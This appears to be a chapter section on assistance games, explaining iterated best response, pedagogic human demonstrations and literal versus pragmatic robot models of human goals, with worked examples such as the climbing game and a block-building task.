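The penalty for asking a question is harder to set than the search depth. In the feeding study, participants told the experimenters which bite they wanted before they began steering, so that the experimenters could check whether they got it. The robot did not use this answer, which would have removed its uncertainty about the goal. But Javdani and colleagues note that many goals, such as where to put an object or how large a bite to cut, are hard to state precisely, and that earlier research found that requiring explicit communication made collaboration less effective. If the penalty for asking about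 the parcel is 1, the robot should ask unless it is more than 92.5% sure who the parcel is for. If a penalty of 3 accurately reflects the burden of the interruption on the person, that threshold drops to 82.5%.

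## Best-response methods and the games they solve exactly

QMDP holds the human's behaviour fixed and improves only the robot's, whereas iterated best response improves both. It applies the person-by-person approach to two players, who take turns switching to a best response until neither policy changes. The result may be far from the best joint policy, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of assistance games in which one round is enough.

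### Improving one player at a time

Each half of a round is easier than the coordinator's problem. When the human's policy is fixed, the robot solves a POMDP without prescriptions. When the robot's policy is fixed, the human solves an ordinary MDP for each θ, because she knows θ and can work out what the robot will do. With 1,000 world states and a robot controller with 20 memory states, each MDP has 20,000 states.

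The value never falls from one step to the next, because a best response earns at least as much as the policy it replaces and the players share the reward. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) proves that the procedure also stops. The paper's version accepts a new controller only if it earns more, and there are finitely many controllers of a given size. It stops when each player's controller is a best response to the other's.

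A small game shows why that pair may not be the best one. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, test learning algorithms on the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier proposed in 1998. Here the human chooses a row, the robot chooses a column, and both receive the number in the table:

| | Robot plays X | Robot plays Y | Robot plays Z |
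|---|---|---|---|
| Human plays A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Human plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Human plays C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts with Z. The human's best response is A, which earns 5. The robot then switches to Y, which raises the payoff to 6, and the human switches to B, which raises it to 7. Now neither can improve the payoff by switching alone. They could earn 11 with C and X, but if only one of them switched, they would earn −30.

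You et al. restart the procedure from many random points. With unlimited restarts, it finds the best pair of controllers of the chosen size with probability 1. In the climbing game, the procedure reaches 11 only if the robot starts with X, so ten random starts have a 1.7% chance of all missing it. Good starting points may be much rarer in larger games, so You et al. also try starting from the solution to an easier problem in which the players share all their observations.

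### Teaching a robot that expects an expert

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study one step of this procedure in games that model apprenticeship. In the learning phase, the human demonstrates a task. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and learns nothing more about θ. When rewards are linear in θ, the robot's best policy in this phase depends only on the mean of θ under its belief, as in the paperclip game. If the human demonstrates as an expert would with no robot around, the robot's best response is to run inverse reinforcement learning and then follow the policy that is optimal for that mean.

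The human's best response to this robot may not be an expert demonstration, and in the original paperclip game it is not. In that game, the robot's best response to her new policy is the same as before, so the procedure stops after her first change.

Finding her exact best response is expensive in larger problems, because she has to plan over the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it for rewards of the form φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) lists the features of a state. A policy's value then depends only on its feature counts, the total amount of each feature it collects on average. The robot tries to match the counts it saw in the demonstration. The human therefore works out the counts φ_θ that the robot would expect to see under the true θ, and chooses the route τ that maximises

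φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward she collects herself, and the second penalises a misleading demonstration. Suppose a step earns 1 in one area and 0.9 in another, and φ_θ is (5.5, 4.5). Ignoring travel, ten steps in the better area earn 10, but with η = 0.1 the penalty reduces the score to 5.95. Six steps there and four in the other area earn 9.6 and score 9.55, so she visits both. Ideally, the penalty would measure how much reward the robot later loses through wrong inferences, but calculating that takes too long.

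Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this rule on a grid with 3 or 10 features. A simulated human steered for the first half of the game, and then the robot took over from a random square. Over 500 random reward parameters, the rule did significantly better than expert demonstration on all three measures: the reward the robot lost, the error in its estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the estimated rewards and by the true ones. In one example, the human using the rule visited both good areas, whereas the expert went straight to the best one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map from the expert.

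The robot's losses were smallest when it expected a moderately noisy human. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her route. When it expected near-perfect behaviour, many values of θ predicted the same route, so she could not show it which one was right. The robot never adapted to being taught, so the test shows the benefit of the human's response but not of a full round, in which the robot would also respond to her.

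### A chain of four models

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add the robot's response to the teaching human. In their version of the game, the robot sees her action before responding. Let V_O(s; θ) be the most the two could earn from state s if the robot also knew θ, and let Q_O(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the value of taking a given pair of actions first. The robot reasons through four models, whose numbers show the order in which they build on each other:

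- **H0** is a human who acts as if she were alone. She chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βᴴ Q_H0), where Q_H0 is what each action is worth to someone finishing the task without help.
- **R1** is a literal robot. It assumes that the human is H0, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βᴿ × expected Q_O).
- **H2** is a pedagogic human. She predicts how R1 would respond to each of her actions, averages Q_O over those responses to get Q_H2, and favours actions with a high Q_H2.
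- **R3** is a pragmatic robot. It interprets her action as coming from H2 and takes the best action under the resulting belief.

Only R3 acts in the real world. Like QMDP, the method computes future value as if the robot will know θ after the current step.

### What a literal robot cannot infer

In the paper's example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. The first two blocks form a stack whichever shape she wants. She then places one block, and the robot places the last. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side of the stack, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

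| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

A perfectly rational H0 who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so she chooses each half the time. Let b be the prior probability of the wide shape. When R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

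b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

R1 should put the last block at the side only if this belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. At b = 0.2 the belief rises only to 1/3, so R1's best response is to put the last block on top and complete the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Because she cannot get the wide shape whatever she does, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

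Assuming a more rational human would not help, since the formula already assumes perfect rationality. In general, let n(θ) be the number of actions that are best for θ when the human works alone. After one of these actions, R1's belief in θ is at most

[b(θ)/n(θ)] / Σ_φ [b(φ)/n(φ)],

where the sum covers every goal φ for which the same action is also best. If there is more than one such goal with positive prior probability, R1 cannot become certain.

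### How an action comes to identify a goal

H2 can break the tie between actions that are equally good for someone working alone. Suppose b = 0.2 and βᴿ = 1. After a block at the side, R1 thinks the tall shape is twice as likely as the wide one, but because it is noisy, it still adds a second block at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, it adds another on top only 12% of the time. The human's actions are therefore worth:

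| What she wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A rational H2 places her block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. R3 knows this, so it becomes certain of the shape after seeing her action. The two now always build the right shape and earn 2, whatever the prior.

R1's noise is essential when b is below 1/3. Without it, R1 would complete the tall shape after either action. A human who wants the wide shape would earn 0 whichever action they took, and one who wants the tall shape would earn 2. H0 would therefore be a best response to R1, so ordinary iterated best response could stop at an average reward of 1.6.

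Too little noise in R1 also causes difficulty, because H2's preference between the actions becomes tiny. For a human who wants the tall shape to choose the top 95% of the time, βᴴ must be about 7 when βᴿ = 1 and about 1,160 when βᴿ = 10. A designer can avoid this by using a moderate βᴿ, since R1 is only a model inside the robot's calculation.

### Why one round can reach the optimum

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 form an optimal pair if the game meets two conditions at the current state and belief:

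- Every goal has its own actions. No action that is best for H2 under one goal is also best for her under another.
- Signalling is free. For every goal θ, each of these actions can still earn V_O(s; θ) if the robot responds correctly.

Such a game is called action-separable. The conditions apply in the limit where H2 and R1 become perfectly rational, with H2's rationality growing fast enough that H2 uses even a tiny advantage.

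For the proof, fix any θ. H2 takes an action that belongs only to θ, so R3 becomes certain of θ. Because signalling loses no reward, R3's response lets the pair earn V_O(s; θ). Both players know θ from then on, as QMDP optimistically assumes, so they can follow the plan that achieves V_O for the rest of the game, however long it lasts.

No joint policy can earn more than V_O(s; θ), because a team in which both players know θ could follow the same policy. H2 and R3 together reach this limit for every θ, so the pair is optimal. Each is also a best response to the other, because changing either one gives another joint policy with the same limit.

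### The cost of checking

The algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions and returns the actions that identify each goal. It runs in O(|Θ| |Aᴴ| |Aᴿ|) time, so with ten goals and four actions per player, it evaluates 160 combinations.

This count assumes that the planner already has Q_O and Q_H0 for every goal. To get them, it must solve two MDPs per goal, one for the pair and one for a human working alone. With 1,000 world states, one round of value iteration for the ten pairs evaluates 160,000 combinations of goal, state and actions. That is practical for ten goals but not for the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ reward parameters in AssistanceZero.

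If the algorithm finds a suitable set of signals, they are optimal whichever βᴿ the designer chose. But it can miss a signal that would sacrifice no reward. In the earlier example of the red and blue buttons, H0 presses both equally often, so R1 learns nothing and H2 has no reason to prefer either button. Either convention for what the buttons mean would work perfectly, but the algorithm reports failure because it relies on the task to suggest what each action means.

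### Games outside the class

A game cannot be action-separable if the human has fewer actions than there are goals. Even the block game is not action-separable at the start, because the human's first block is the same for both shapes. This does no harm because the shapes share their first two blocks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case where an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

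Iterated best response can get stuck in such games. In the earlier example with six dishes and two buttons, suppose the robot brings tray C after button 1 and tray A after button 2, and the human presses button 1 for dishes 2 to 5 and button 2 for dishes 1 and 6. They succeed five times out of six, and neither can improve on this by changing strategy alone. If they used trays A and B instead, they would always succeed. Finding the best code in such one-round games is NP-hard in general, so a fast method cannot avoid every failure of this kind.

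The second condition excludes any signal that lowers the reward. In the three-value paperclip game, a human with θ = 0.48 gives up 0.04 in reward by making one of each item. The pair then gets 51 instead of the 51.04 it could get if the robot already knew θ, so the algorithm reports failure. Yet H2 and a rational R3 would still reach the best joint policy. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the algorithm offers no alternative plan for games that don't meet them.

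### Humans who are noisy or do not teach

The proof also assumes a nearly perfect human. In the block game with b = 0.2 and βᴿ = 1, R3's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side is 71% if βᴴ is 5, but only 31% if βᴴ is 1. When βᴴ is 1, R3 builds the wrong shape, as R1 does.

With a Boltzmann-rational human, value can even fall from one step to the next. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) analyses a similar exchange between a noisy speaker and a listener. Each step improves a trade-off that includes expected utility, but only the listener's step maximises expected utility itself. Likewise, in the earlier example where the robot responds more helpfully to the human's worse action, the robot's step raises the average reward slightly, but the human's next step lowers it by more.

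A larger risk is that the human doesn't teach at all. If she acts as H0 and wants the tall shape, she places her block at the side half the time, and R3 wrongly concludes that she wants the wide one. With rational players and b = 0.2, the average rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this ordering holds in any shared-reward game. A literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal human, which in turn does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The proof assumes that each robot is a best response to its model of the human, and that the literal robot does at least as well with the teaching human as with the literal human.

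Milli and Dragan also used routes that 60 people had taken through grids, where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching it. The literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot was with people who were not. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, though not significantly.

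One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, but it still beat the literal robot, so the people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted their actions better did not improve its inferences.

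Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the result even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. In the block game, she can use this control only if she knows how the robot will respond. If some people teach and the rest act as if alone, the pragmatic robot earns more at b = 0.2 only when more than half teach.

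Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test their method only on the block game, with simulated humans. The game ends after the robot's next block, so the experiment doesn't test whether one round is enough in a longer game. R3 doesn't need to infer the shape, because placing the last block at the side is right in both cases. A robot that always placed it there would do just as well with a human who knew this.
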